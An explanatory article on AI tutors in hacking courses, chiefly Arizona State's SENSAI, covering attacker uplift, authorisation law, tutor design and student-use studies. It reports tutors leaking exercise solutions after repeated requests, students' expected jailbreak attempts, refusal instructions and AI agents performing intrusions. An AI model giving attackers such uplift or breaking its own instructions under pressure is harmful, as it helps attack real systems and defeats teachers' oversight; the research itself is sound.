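# AI tutors for offensive security training and the help they could give attackers

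## What is an AI hacking tutor, and what does "uplift" mean?

An AI hacking tutor is a language-model assistant that guides students learning offensive security, which is the practice of finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. This is legal when the system's owner has authorised it. Companies and public bodies pay for this work so they can repair the weaknesses before criminals find them.

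The knowledge these tutors teach is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. An explanation that gets a student past a hard exercise could also help someone attack a stranger's server. Researchers call the size of that help "uplift", which is how much better people perform with AI than similar people do without it. Measured uplift depends heavily on what "without it" means.

### Practice exercises and paid break-ins

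Professionals do this work through penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a real system to report its weaknesses. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) describes one that the two men carried out for Iowa's state courts. The courts hired them to test computer systems and buildings, and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. They got into every building on the list, often by trivial means, and reported the weaknesses and how to fix them.

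Beginners start with a safer kind of practice called capture the flag (CTF), an exercise or contest in which players exploit a deliberately weak system to obtain a secret text string, the flag. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an Arizona State University course that consists largely of such exercises. The course has 396 of them across nine modules, worth 80% of the grade. Each pairs a written task with a self-contained practice machine that has a flag hidden on it.

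In a beginner's web exercise, a student might start a practice machine that runs a small website, with the task of getting a file that visitors should not be able to see. The student first uses the site normally to learn how it behaves, then tries odd inputs. One of them produces an error, which suggests that the program behind the page acts on whatever a visitor types without checking it. The lecture covered this kind of mistake, so the student works out an input that makes the program return the file, probably after several failures. The file contains a line of text in a fixed format. The student pastes it into the course platform, which marks the exercise as solved.

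A correct flag is good evidence that a person or an AI got into the target system, but much weaker evidence that the student understood why the attack worked.

A lecturer can explain a class of security mistake in ten minutes, but students learn to find an instance of it in an unfamiliar program by searching and mostly failing. Tompkins and colleagues note that many professionals learned mainly this way rather than through formal coursework. They also note that beginners face unfamiliar tools and open-ended problems with little structure, and that many get discouraged and quit.

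A mentor would help, but mentors are scarcer in security than in other areas of computing because the job takes deep and often specialised expertise. Courses rarely have enough teaching assistants, and some students feel uncomfortable asking them for help. Tompkins and colleagues add that students with marginalised identities find mentors especially hard to reach. These problems make an assistant that is available at any hour appealing.

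### Tutor, chatbot, agent

AI can help with the web exercise in different ways. An AI tutor is an assistant set up to guide a learner through an exercise without completing it for them. If the student shows it the error message, a tutor that works as intended asks what the message implies or points back to the relevant lecture. A general chatbot gives the student an explanation if they ask for one, and may give them the finished input if they ask for that. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and pursue a task over many steps. The student gives it the task description, and it explores the site, tries inputs, reads the results and returns the flag, so the student may learn nothing.

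Chatbots were tried in security training as early as spring 2023, when Lisa Lam, an intern at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, used ChatGPT in a beginners' CTF contest. It explained a Caesar cipher (a code that shifts each letter along the alphabet) well but failed to solve one after repeated attempts. Chatbots have since overcome that weakness, but while it lasted it accidentally made ChatGPT something of a tutor, because students had to solve the problems themselves.

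The same underlying model can fill any of these roles. The Arizona State tutor, SENSAI, ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Its developers made it a tutor by instructing it to act as a Socratic mentor, one who teaches by asking questions, and by giving it no access to the solutions. Without those instructions, the same model is a chatbot. It becomes an agent when it is given tools and permission to keep going, though how good an agent depends on the model. "Tutor" therefore describes how a model is set up, not a safer kind of AI, and a student who dislikes the tutor's questions can easily switch to a chatbot.

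The distinction also limits how widely one paper's findings apply. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier trial by the same organisation, RAND, had found that people with AI help generally struggled. Both findings can be right, because the trial concerned people working with an assistant, while the 2026 paper concerned agents doing the work.

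### Authorisation

During the Iowa test, a state trooper checked De Mercurio and Wynn's papers at one building and let them continue, and their contact sent congratulations in the morning. At a courthouse later in the same engagement, by their account, they found an unlocked door late at night, carried on testing until the alarm went off, and waited for the police. Six officers checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and had them jailed, and prosecutors brought felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison. The county settled in January 2026, for $600,000 according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

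The two men did much the same thing in both buildings. They and the sheriff disagreed about whether they had permission, and the law on computer intrusion also depends on permission. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a 2001 treaty, obliges its members to outlaw intentional access to a computer system "without right". Its explanatory report excludes access that the system's owner has authorised, and gives security testing as an example. In Britain, section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data when the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The section doesn't specify how the person gets in, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison.

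Technique does matter somewhat. The treaty also covers making or distributing tools designed mainly for computer crime, but only where the person intends a crime. It exempts tools for authorised testing, and it lets countries limit the hacking offence to cases where the intruder got past a security measure.

The hard cases involve people who mean well but don't have permission. Someone who probes a stranger's website, finds a flaw and reports it may have committed a crime, even though the report helps the owner. Under the US Department of Justice's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act policy, updated in May 2022, prosecutors should decline such cases when the evidence shows good-faith security research. But the policy is internal guidance and gives defendants no rights in court. Britain has been moving towards a statutory defence. In May 2026 the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for one, welcomed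 a government commitment to amend the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the British government, called the proposal "much narrower" than the protection researchers had hoped for, in comments published by The Record.

This dividing line is hard for an AI model to apply, because a technical question doesn't show whether the user has permission. A student stuck on a practice machine and a criminal stuck on a company's server can type the same question. The machines on a course platform exist to be attacked, so a tutor that can see the student's practice machine has good grounds to assume permission. A general chatbot often has only the user's word, and AI companies' rules on authorised use have to address that problem.

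### What "without AI" means

For an exercise that people either solve or fail, uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose that 100 novices try an exercise with a new chatbot and 60 solve it. To know what the chatbot contributed, researchers need a comparison group of similar people, and they have to decide what those people may use. With invented numbers:

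| Comparison group has | Comparison group's success rate | Uplift, in percentage points | Success rate with new chatbot ÷ comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 10% | 50 | 6.0 |
| A search engine | 35% | 25 | 1.7 |
| An older chatbot | 50% | 10 | 1.2 |

Every row has the same chatbot and the same 60 successes, but a headline could accurately report 50 points of uplift or 10, depending on the row.

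*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing against a search engine. It defines harmful uplift as the gain beyond what conventional tools already allow, and a comparison group with no internet understates what people can already do. An older chatbot is arguably the right comparison for the narrower question of whether releasing a particular model changes anything, since a malicious person could already use the previous one. Strictly, that row measures the gain from one model to the next, because the comparison group has AI too. But if developers always compare with the previous model, five releases that each add 10 points will each look harmless, even though together they take novices from 10% to 60%.

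Even the search-engine comparison is getting harder to run. Search engines now include AI, and people in the comparison group can use commercial chatbots after hours, particularly if the study pays bonuses for success, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Both problems usually make uplift look smaller. If a fifth of the search-engine group used the new chatbot and did as well as the chatbot group did, the search-engine group's success rate would rise from 35% to 40%, and the measured uplift would fall from 25 points to 20.

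Organisations also use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI safety institute applied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model over another, with no people involved. The paper proposes a template sentence that requires researchers to state who took part, what the task was, what the comparison group had and over what period. Claims that do not fit this template usually go beyond what the study tested.

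### Whose uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the two success rates instead of subtracting, as in the table's last column. The choice matters most when a study includes both novices and experts. If AI raises novices from 2% to 12% and experts from 60% to 80%, the experts gain twice as many percentage points (20 against 10), but the novices improve sixfold and the experts by only a third. They suggest planning studies around a fivefold improvement as the smallest effect of safety concern, but nobody whose success rate starts above 20% can improve that much. Such a threshold will therefore pick up new attackers but miss a dangerous improvement in existing ones.

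The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has made an impossible task possible, but that inference is risky with small groups. A group of 20 people with a true success rate of 5% will have no successes by chance more than a third of the time.

Subtraction is the better default for measuring uplift in hacking, and it is how RAND reported its trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to carry out attack chains, the sequences of steps that make up a complete intrusion, and gave about half of them AI. On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points and technically skilled participants gained 5. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so the gap between the groups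 is only suggestive.

A success rate of 1% may matter, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, but such rare successes are hard to detect in a study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a reasonable start for detecting something that happens about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, a study would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes.

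Vaccaro and colleagues also want a comparison with the AI working alone. If the AI solves 60% of the exercises by itself and novices using it also solve 60%, the novices may just be submitting its answers.

### Learning and assisted performance

Everything so far concerns assisted performance, which is what a person achieves while using the AI. Learning is what they can later do without it. To measure learning, researchers test both groups again without the AI, and the group that had used it can do worse than the other group, even if it did better with the AI's help.

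*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the later exam, where nobody had AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 354 adults and others recruited to solve fraction problems. Those who had worked with AI did worse on their own and gave up more readily.

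AI assistance does not always impair learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares two randomised trials. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. In the other, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by a modest 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both trials, people who used AI to understand the material did better than those who had it produce the work. But participants chose how to use it, so those who did better may have been stronger or keener learners to begin with. None of these trials involved hacking.

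Learners are also poor judges of whether a tutor has taught them or only helped them perform. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game better with AI help but showed no reliable advantage after the help was removed. They still rated their success in the unaided round higher than the comparison group rated its own. Student satisfaction with a tutor is therefore weak evidence that the tutor teaches.

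A teacher wants students to learn, and a solved exercise matters only as a sign that they have. An attacker can settle for assisted performance as long as the assistant keeps working. If the provider closes the account or the model starts refusing, the attacker is left with whatever they have learned, so a tutor that teaches well gives a malicious student skills that the provider cannot take back. Providers cannot cut off access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

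## How does a tutor built into a hacking course work?

A general model becomes a tutor mostly through the material that the course platform sends it with each question. The best-documented example is SENSAI, the Arizona State tutor on pwn.college, the university's free online platform for hacking exercises. Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili (2025) describe in *SENSAI* how they built it and print its full instructions. Anyone can open an account on the platform. When they wrote, more than 2,500 people used it each month, over 1,000 of them Arizona State students, so the tutor also serves many people its teachers have never met.

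### One question, step by step

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the system with a student writing a short program in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. The student saves the program, runs the tool that converts it to machine code, and gets an error.

The student does all this in a browser, but the files are stored and the commands run in a container, a self-contained Linux system on the platform's servers. The platform can therefore monitor the work without the student having to install or copy anything. One monitoring tool runs in the core of the operating system and records everything that appears in the student's terminal, the window that shows commands and their results. Another detects when a file changes.

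The student opens a chat window and asks about the error. The platform then puts together one long request, which contains:

- standing instructions on how to behave as a tutor
- the description of the exercise
- the conversation so far
- the new question
- recent terminal output and the latest saved file

SENSAI sends the student's question and a snapshot of their terminal and file to a language model, which was GPT-4o in both published studies of the tutor. The model first writes "thinking" that the student never sees, then a reply. Nelson and colleagues added this hidden step because earlier research had found that GPT-4 answers better when it writes out its reasoning first. If the student changes the program and asks again, the platform takes a new snapshot.

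The model retains nothing between requests, so the platform resends the conversation each time, including the hidden thinking but leaving out old snapshots to save money. According to Tompkins and colleagues, the conversation starts over when the student switches exercises or restarts one. Students can also turn off the sharing of their terminal and files, though few did.

### Why the tutor watches the terminal

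Beginners often leave out information needed to diagnose their problem. In one session, a student pasted part of a Python error message without the line that showed the error. An experienced volunteer on the course's Discord chat server had tried to help but could not work out what was wrong. SENSAI had the rest of the message from the terminal record and guided the student towards a fix.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how long students took to solve an exercise after their last message to the tutor. The median was just under 4 minutes in sessions where the student had done something in the terminal or a file before every message, and 7 minutes 20 seconds in sessions with nothing in the terminal or files. The gap was much wider for harder cases. It took 11 minutes for 65% of the first group of sessions to end in a solution, and 48 minutes for 65% of the second.

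Some of that gap probably comes from the students' own activity rather than from what the tutor could see. A student who tries something between every two messages is working hard and may already be close to the answer, while a student with a blank terminal may not have started. A middle group, whose sessions had some terminal or file content but no steady activity, had a median of 7 minutes 5 seconds. That was barely better than with no content, which suggests that the students' activity accounts for much of the difference. At the 65% mark the middle group took 30 minutes, so the extra information may have helped more when the problem was hard.

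Tompkins and colleagues found that students pasted in or described the state of their work in about 22% of their messages, even though the tutor automatically received the contents of their terminal and file. They suggest that future tutors show students what information the system receives.

### The instructions

SENSAI's standing instructions are a few hundred words of ordinary English. Besides Socratic questioning, the model is supposed to get students to describe what they have tried, send them to the Discord server when it is in doubt rather than risk a wrong answer, and decline requests unrelated to the current exercise. Nelson and colleagues describe no separate filter that checks the replies, so all of this depends on the model following its instructions.

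Small details in the wording of the tutor's instructions can mislead the model. The instructions explain that the student works under the username "hacker" and must manipulate a program to read a protected file, the flag. Given little other background, the model tended to answer as if every exercise contained a security hole. Many don't, and some only ask the student to show a basic skill, such as writing a simple program. Students who understood the exercise could correct the tutor and then get useful help from it, but beginners who didn't know where to start could waste time looking for a hole that wasn't there.

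### Why the tutor doesn't have the answers

Nelson and colleagues withheld the solution to each exercise from the tutor, although a human teaching assistant usually knows it and the tutor would give better advice if it did too. They assumed that their security students would try to jailbreak the tutor (trick it into breaking its instructions) "if there is any hidden information to be gained". If they find a fact that would help the tutor and that students are also allowed to know, they add it to the exercise itself, where both can see it.

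Without a solution on file, the model has to work out the exercise itself, and it sometimes gets it wrong. SENSAI once told a student that the course used a simplified version of Linux system calls, the numbered requests that programs make to the operating system, and supplied a number to use. The course used the ordinary version, and the model had made up the simplified one. Access to a solution might have prevented the error.

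In spring 2025, contrary to expectations, Tompkins and colleagues saw no systematic attempts by students to get round the tutor's instructions. Students who wanted the answer mostly kept asking for it, with growing frustration. The data can't show whether removing the solution worked or whether few students would have tried anything cleverer anyway.

Asking again sometimes worked. One student asked six times for the commands to a cryptography exercise, and the tutor eventually gave away enough to solve it. Even without the stored solution, a tutor can reveal whatever the model works out itself, so withholding that solution protects less each time the developers switch to a better model.

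### What it cost

In about a year, 2,742 people used SENSAI in 15,413 sessions, with a total of 178,074 messages. OpenAI charged $1,979 for this, or 72 cents per user, 13 cents per session and 1.1 cents per message. The message count probably includes the tutor's replies, in which case a question and its answer together cost about 2.2 cents.

Roughly 80% of the bill was for text sent to the model and 20% for text it wrote, because the tutor sends the instructions, the conversation and a snapshot of the student's work with even a five-word question. Cost is also one reason Nelson and colleagues left out lecture transcripts, which would have made every request longer.

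They compare the total to the cost of one undergraduate teaching assistant. This slightly understates the tutor's cost, because the total covers only OpenAI's charges and not the servers or the work of building the system. The average user also had fewer than six sessions. Students taking the course for credit can use it far more. The 309 whom Tompkins and colleagues studied sent 142,526 queries in one semester, about 461 each. At 2.2 cents a query, that would come to roughly $10 per student, which is still very cheap for help available at any hour.

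### What it runs on now

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and pwn.college has since moved SENSAI to newer models. In fall 2025 pwn.college still described the tutor to students as "a GPT-4 instance", probably shorthand for GPT-4o. By summer 2026 it ran on GPT-5.2, and by that fall on GPT-5.6, according to the summer and fall editions of pwn.college's *Syllabus* (2026).

The published findings therefore describe a tutor running on a much weaker model than the one students use today. Some errors that Nelson and colleagues reported may now be rare. But a model that makes fewer mistakes can also solve more exercises, so the instruction not to give out answers matters more.

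The course's rules have also tightened. In fall 2025 students could use SENSAI freely up to a usage limit, and the course generally allowed other AI tools, but warned that AI had already been "extremely detrimental" to many students' success. In 2026 students may ask ChatGPT or Claude to explain a concept but not to suggest the next step in an exercise they haven't finished. They have to use SENSAI for that, and staff can see how they use it. Students also have to solve some exercises again in a recorded session, without SENSAI, and explain their reasoning. A student who got the tutor to give away answers will probably struggle there.

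### Tutors that look things up

SENSAI gives the model a live view of the student's work but no teaching material beyond the exercise description. Other developers have done roughly the opposite with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the request.

*An AI Agent Workflow for Generating Contextual Cybersecurity Hints* (Wang, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, tried in an introductory course with about 150 students. The instructor puts course documents in a folder. Software cuts them into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A student who is stuck types a command in Discord with the project's name and a question. The system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and sends them to o3-mini,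 an OpenAI model, with instructions to write a short hint based only on that material. The hint arrives about 30 seconds later.

The documents include grading rubrics and solution manuals, the kind of material that Arizona State kept from its tutor. The hints can therefore follow the instructor's intended solution, but users might also be able to extract that solution from the tutor. Wang and colleagues say that the hints helped students without revealing full solutions, though some came close. When a student asked for help with a password-cracking assignment, the bot replied with a four-point plan that included an exact command to run.

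The system also sorts questions before answering them. It asks students to rephrase unclear questions and rejects those that are off topic. It warns students who send inappropriate messages, and may stop responding to a student who gets enough warnings. The warnings discourage students from abusing the bot, but they don't test whether someone plans to attack a real system. When the classification is uncertain, the system lets the question through, because Wang and colleagues preferred answering a bad question to ignoring a good one.

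They classed 69.7% of the 396 hints as valid and appropriate to the assignment. Another 11.6% were out of scope, and the rest involved unclear questions or project names that the system didn't recognise. The trial also produced few hints, with fewer than three per student on average. They collected no formal feedback from students during the trial, so the 69.7% figure doesn't measure what students learned from the hints.

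An instructor is supposed to approve, edit or reject each hint before the student sees it, but this review seems to have been optional. Wang and colleagues print exchanges in which the bot replies to students directly, and they say it answered most homework questions "without additional human intervention".

Instructor approval is more central to a related system that Wolff, Weiss and colleagues presented in *EDUHints* (June 2025). The system combines retrieval with a small language model that runs locally, which they chose because large models can be expensive and usually require sending student data to an outside company. The instructor reviews every hint and so stays in contact with students who are stuck. The published test consisted of three short surveys of 15 students, far too few to show whether the hints taught them anything.

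The privacy concern applies to SENSAI, which sends the contents of students' terminals to OpenAI. Tompkins and colleagues reduced the risk by turning off the setting that lets OpenAI train models on the data. They add that the container holds no student data and lasts only as long as the attempt, although a student could still type personal details into a question.

*SLMs Meet GraphRAG*, a follow-up to EDUHints, reports that small models using ordinary retrieval fall short on open-ended or multi-step questions, where the student needs to see how a threat, a tool and a strategy fit together. Finding the most similar passage doesn't help much when the answer depends on how several passages connect. The paper proposes GraphRAG, which stores the material as a network of linked concepts. EDUHints was tied to a single training platform, so Cook, Weiss and Mache (2026) rebuilt it as an open-source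 library that other platforms can use if they can record what students do.

### A commercial tutor

*Beside every great defender is AI Tutor*, an undated product announcement from the security training company RangeForce, describes an assistant for corporate security teams, which defend systems. It runs on OpenAI's technology and opens inside RangeForce's practice labs. Users can ask about a mistyped command or have the assistant explain a lab in any of about 80 languages besides English. It has internet access, so it can also answer questions well beyond the lab, such as ones about the criminal groups that use a particular kind of malware.

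RangeForce mainly argues that busy staff abandon training when they get stuck, so the assistant is meant to help them continue. In its announcement, the company mentions no policy of withholding answers and no limits on misuse. Marketing posts often omit such details, so this is weak evidence that the product lacks them.

Users send the RangeForce assistant screenshots of what they are looking at. A screenshot can come from any computer, so it is weaker evidence of permission than SENSAI's direct view of the practice container.

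### Which features limit misuse

In a hacking course, misuse can mean cheating on the exercises or using the tutor to attack someone else's system. Most of the features above were designed to teach students or prevent cheating, and they do less to prevent real attacks.

| Feature | Helps teaching? | Limits cheating? | Limits attacks on real systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the terminal and files | Yes, advice fits the student's work | No | Slightly, by showing that the target is a practice machine |
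| Questions instead of answers | That is the aim | Yes, while the model complies | Slightly, by slowing the user down |
| No stored solution | No, and it can make advice worse | Yes, but less with stronger models | No |
| Refusal of unrelated requests | Yes, keeps students on task | No | Yes, while the model complies |
| Practice container | Yes, a safe place to fail | No | Yes, for the exercise itself |
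| Staff monitoring | Yes, shows where students struggle | Yes | Yes, if staff notice and act |
| Instructor approval of hints | Yes, catches wrong hints | Yes | Yes, but an instructor must be available |

Only one of SENSAI's instructions, to refuse unrelated requests, bears directly on a user with a real target. Nelson and colleagues present it as a way to keep students focused, and they report no test of how reliably it works. It also can't stop users from applying what they learn on practice websites to real ones.

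Human review is the strongest check in the table, since a teacher can notice that a question doesn't match any exercise. It is also the hardest to scale, because if a teacher has to approve every hint, students may have to wait for help at midnight, when a tutor is most useful. SENSAI's monitoring is a compromise: students get answers immediately, and staff can look at the conversations later. Tompkins and colleagues suggest that software could flag conversations that are repeating themselves without progress and pass them to a teaching assistant. They propose this to help struggling students, but similar review could also alert teachers to worrying conversations.

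The container confines practice attacks to a machine built for them, unless someone finds a way out. Arizona State expects its students to look for one, and offers 10–20% extra credit, "and maybe even a job", to anyone who reports a flaw that lets them escape the container or has a similarly serious effect on the platform. Students who exploit such a flaw without reporting it face a charge of academic dishonesty.

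## Do students learn more with an AI tutor?

Nobody has yet shown that students learn more about hacking with an AI tutor than without one. The best evidence on how students use a tutor comes from spring 2025, when Tompkins and colleagues followed 309 of the 720 students enrolled in the Arizona State course. They recorded what students asked SENSAI and which exercises they solved, then surveyed them at the end of the semester. But every student could use the tutor, so the study had no comparison group. Solving an exercise with help available also doesn't show that a student could solve it alone later.

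### What students asked

The students sent 142,526 queries in 25,261 conversations, where a conversation is everything one student asked about one exercise. The median student sent 353 queries. Of the students surveyed, 77% said they had known little or nothing about security before the course.

Two researchers labelled 4,000 queries by hand to work out a scheme, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then applied it to the whole set.

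| What the student wanted | Share of queries | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| To check or fix their own work | 34.7% | Asking what an error means |
| To pass on information | 21.8% | Pasting terminal output with no question |
| To carry out a particular step | 17.2% | Asking how to add a header to a web request |
| To get unstuck | 13.3% | Asking how to start |
| To understand something | 7.8% | Asking what an exit code means |
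| A full solution | 3.5% | Asking for a complete script |
| Something else | 1.7% | Asking for a deadline extension |

The model's labels agreed well with the human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers revised the model's instructions over eight rounds using the same pool of hand-labelled queries that they used to measure agreement.

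The 3.5% figure makes requests for answers look rarer than they were, though it is reassuring for teachers who worry about cheating. Conversations averaged between five and six queries, and a student needs only one successful request to get the answer. About 19% of conversations with four or more queries contained at least one request for the full solution.

Students also seldom asked the tutor to explain a concept. Human teaching assistants helping with a bug often explain the concept behind it unprompted, but SENSAI often did so only when asked.

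### Three kinds of conversation

Just over half of the conversations had three queries or fewer, and Tompkins and colleagues call these "short". A student might confirm an approach or fix one bug and then leave.

The researchers sorted the longer conversations with a mixture hidden Markov model. In this model, each conversation is a sequence of query types, such as "stuck, fix, fix, information", and each query depends on a goal that can't be observed directly. For example, a student who wants to find a bug is likely to send different types of query from one who wants to understand the exercise. The model estimates how goals lead to queries and how students move from one goal to the next. It can also fit several such patterns at once and assign each conversation to the most likely one. A model with two patterns fitted best, and the researchers named the patterns "reactive" and "proactive"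 after looking at what they contained.

In a reactive conversation, the student typically starts confused, pastes in code or errors, and waits for the tutor to find the problem. One student working on a firewall exercise sent nine queries in a row, mostly pasted commands and complaints that nothing had happened. In a proactive conversation, the student asks narrower questions and uses the answers. Another student had a password that looked right but kept failing. After two exchanges, the student guessed that a stray line break was the cause and asked how to send the password without it.

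| Style | Share of conversations | Exercise solved | Asked for a full solution at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 53.7% | 94.6% | – |
| Proactive | 22.5% | 90.7% | 11.8% |
| Reactive | 23.8% | 87.5% | 25.8% |

These labels are approximate. The model's confidence in its choice was at least 70% for about three-quarters of the long conversations, and the rest could plausibly have been labeled differently.

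Easy exercises produce short conversations because there is little to ask, so the table is not evidence that students should keep their conversations short. In the opening Linux module, where one or two commands can solve an exercise, two-thirds of conversations were short and students solved 99% of the exercises they asked about. Conversations also end when students succeed. A student who gets unstuck after two queries has no reason to send a fourth, while a student who is still stuck carries on and moves into one of the two groups with longer conversations.

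Short conversations did better than reactive ones by a statistically significant margin in eight of the nine modules. The exception was reverse engineering, where students work out how a program behaves by examining it. In that module, the practice program gives specific error messages, such as that an image has the wrong width. Tompkins and colleagues suggest that reactive students do worst when a failed attempt produces little explanation, because they then have nothing useful to paste. This is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. After statistical adjustment, one of the largest gaps was in a basic module on web requests and databases, which they don't single out for unhelpful errors.

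### Do better questions lead to more solved exercises?

The comparison between proactive and reactive conversations is more useful, because both are long. But strong students might prefer one style, and some modules are much harder than others. Each student also contributed about 80 conversations on average, which are not independent observations.

Tompkins and colleagues dealt with this using a mixed-effects logistic regression:

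log-odds of solving = module + style + (module × style) + student

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The "module × style" term lets the effect of style differ between modules. The "student" term gives each student a separate baseline, so a student who solves nearly everything doesn't make their favourite style look better than it is. The model is "mixed" because it estimates the module and style effects directly but treats the students' baselines as random draws from a wider population.

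Before adjustment, the odds of success were nearly 10 to 1 in proactive conversations and 7 to 1 in reactive ones, an odds ratio of about 1.4. After adjustment, the odds ratio averaged over modules was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.51), a statistically significant but modest difference.

None of the nine differences within single modules was significant. The raw gap was under 1 percentage point in the first module and 14.3 points in the last, which covers memory corruption and other attacks on compiled programs. But the last module had only 475 long conversations, and its estimated odds ratio of 1.62 had a confidence interval of 0.92 to 2.84, so proactive students could have done slightly worse or much better. Significance was also harder to reach because students solved most exercises whatever their style, which left few failures to compare, and because the tests corrected for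 multiple comparisons. In three of the middle modules, the estimated odds ratios were between 1.05 and 1.09, so there may have been almost no difference.

The researchers also separated two explanations combined in the average, that better students tend to be proactive and that being proactive helps. On the first, students whose long conversations were half proactive had a success rate about 3.1 percentage points above that of students whose long conversations were only a quarter proactive. On the second, a given student was about 1.3 points more likely to solve an exercise in their proactive conversations than in their reactive ones.

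Even the 1.3 points may reflect how well students already understood a topic rather than how they asked questions. A student can ask precise questions about a topic they half understand and vague ones about a topic they can't follow, and they would solve more exercises on the first topic anyway. Teaching students to ask better questions takes little effort and probably does no harm, but this study gives little reason to expect a large improvement from it.

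### Did using the tutor help at all?

Tompkins and colleagues found no measurable advantage for students who used the tutor more. The study's most direct evidence is in an appendix, where they compared, for each module, the grades of students who had at least two conversations with the tutor to those of students who had one or none. The difference was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −1.7 to +2.1.

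The tutor may still have helped. Students who struggle have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit. The less active group could also get help elsewhere, from teaching assistants, the course's Discord server or, against the rules, ChatGPT. But a large effect on grades would probably have shown up in this comparison.

Nelson and colleagues had earlier reported a result that looks much more favourable. The median time to solve the exercise was 23 minutes after a first message to SENSAI, compared with 1 hour 43 minutes after a first message to the Discord server. Some of that gap must be waiting time, since a person has to see a Discord message before answering it. Students may also have taken their harder problems to Discord, sometimes after SENSAI had failed to help, and 424 people had used both. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the result mainly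 as evidence that help from SENSAI is easier to get.

Finishing faster is an advantage, particularly for someone studying alone at night. But a tutor that simply gave out answers would have produced even faster times, so the times alone don't show that students learned more.

The 309 participants weren't a random sample either. They agreed to share their data, used the tutor at least once, finished the course and completed the survey. Their median completion rate in each module was within 4.8 percentage points of the whole course's, so they don't seem to have been unusually strong students. But the sample leaves out students who quit, and keeping discouraged beginners from quitting is one of the main things a tutor is supposed to do.

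### Did students lean on it too much?

Solved exercises are weak evidence of learning if the tutor gave students the solutions. To check how often this happened, Tompkins and colleagues read SENSAI's last reply in 379 conversations about fairly simple exercises, where a leaked answer would be easy to spot. That reply gave the student a solution in 14.5% of the conversations. They think this figure overstates how often SENSAI gave answers away, because students tend to stop asking once they have the answer.

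Only 7 of the 379 final replies probed the student's thinking, though I would expect a Socratic tutor to end many conversations with a question.

Far more often, the tutor told the student what to do next (46%) or broke the problem into steps and explained the ideas behind them (27%). These figures cover only final replies, and the tutor may have asked more questions earlier. Advice about the next step reveals much less than an answer would, but a student can follow a series of such steps to the flag without being able to plan them alone.

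Some reactive conversations seem to show that kind of dependence. One student asked the tutor to check a file, asked how to make the change it suggested, reported that the program still wasn't working, and then did the same with the next suggestion. Another sent 13 queries about debugging assembly code before asking for the answer outright. Ten students said in the survey that they had cut back on using the tutor because they worried it was interfering with their learning.

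### What the students thought

Of the 293 students whose survey answers counted, 56% agreed that SENSAI helped them understand concepts and 52% that it helped them complete exercises. Only 41% agreed that they could trust what it told them. (The researchers excluded the other 16 participants from the survey results because they said they had never used the tutor, although the logs showed that they had.)

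Most of the students who could compare SENSAI with a human teaching assistant preferred the human. Of these students, 61% said SENSAI was worse at clearing up confusion, 58% said it was worse at explaining concepts, and 50.4% said it was worse at finding bugs. Students liked that it was always available, and a few said they didn't feel judged by it. Nelson and colleagues also saw this at workshops, where some learners asked SENSAI simple questions because they didn't want to bother the tutor in the room.

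By the end of the semester, 168 of the 293 students had stopped using SENSAI or used it less. Nearly half of them said it was bad at harder exercises, and others complained that it was repetitive or wrong. Thirteen had moved to other resources, including one who switched to ChatGPT running o3, a stronger OpenAI model, because SENSAI didn't seem to reason much about the problem. Eleven felt they no longer needed the help.

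GPT-4o's weakness on hard exercises seems a better explanation for the poor ratings than students using the tutor badly. Students who held more proactive conversations didn't rate the tutor as more useful, and they trusted it less. SENSAI now runs on newer models, which may have removed much of that weakness.

An earlier survey by Nelson and colleagues was far more positive, with 78% of respondents finding SENSAI useful and 83% saying it helped them learn. However, only 42 of the 2,742 users responded, and people who liked the tutor were probably more likely to respond. The later survey offered extra credit and reached many more ordinary students, so its results deserve more weight.

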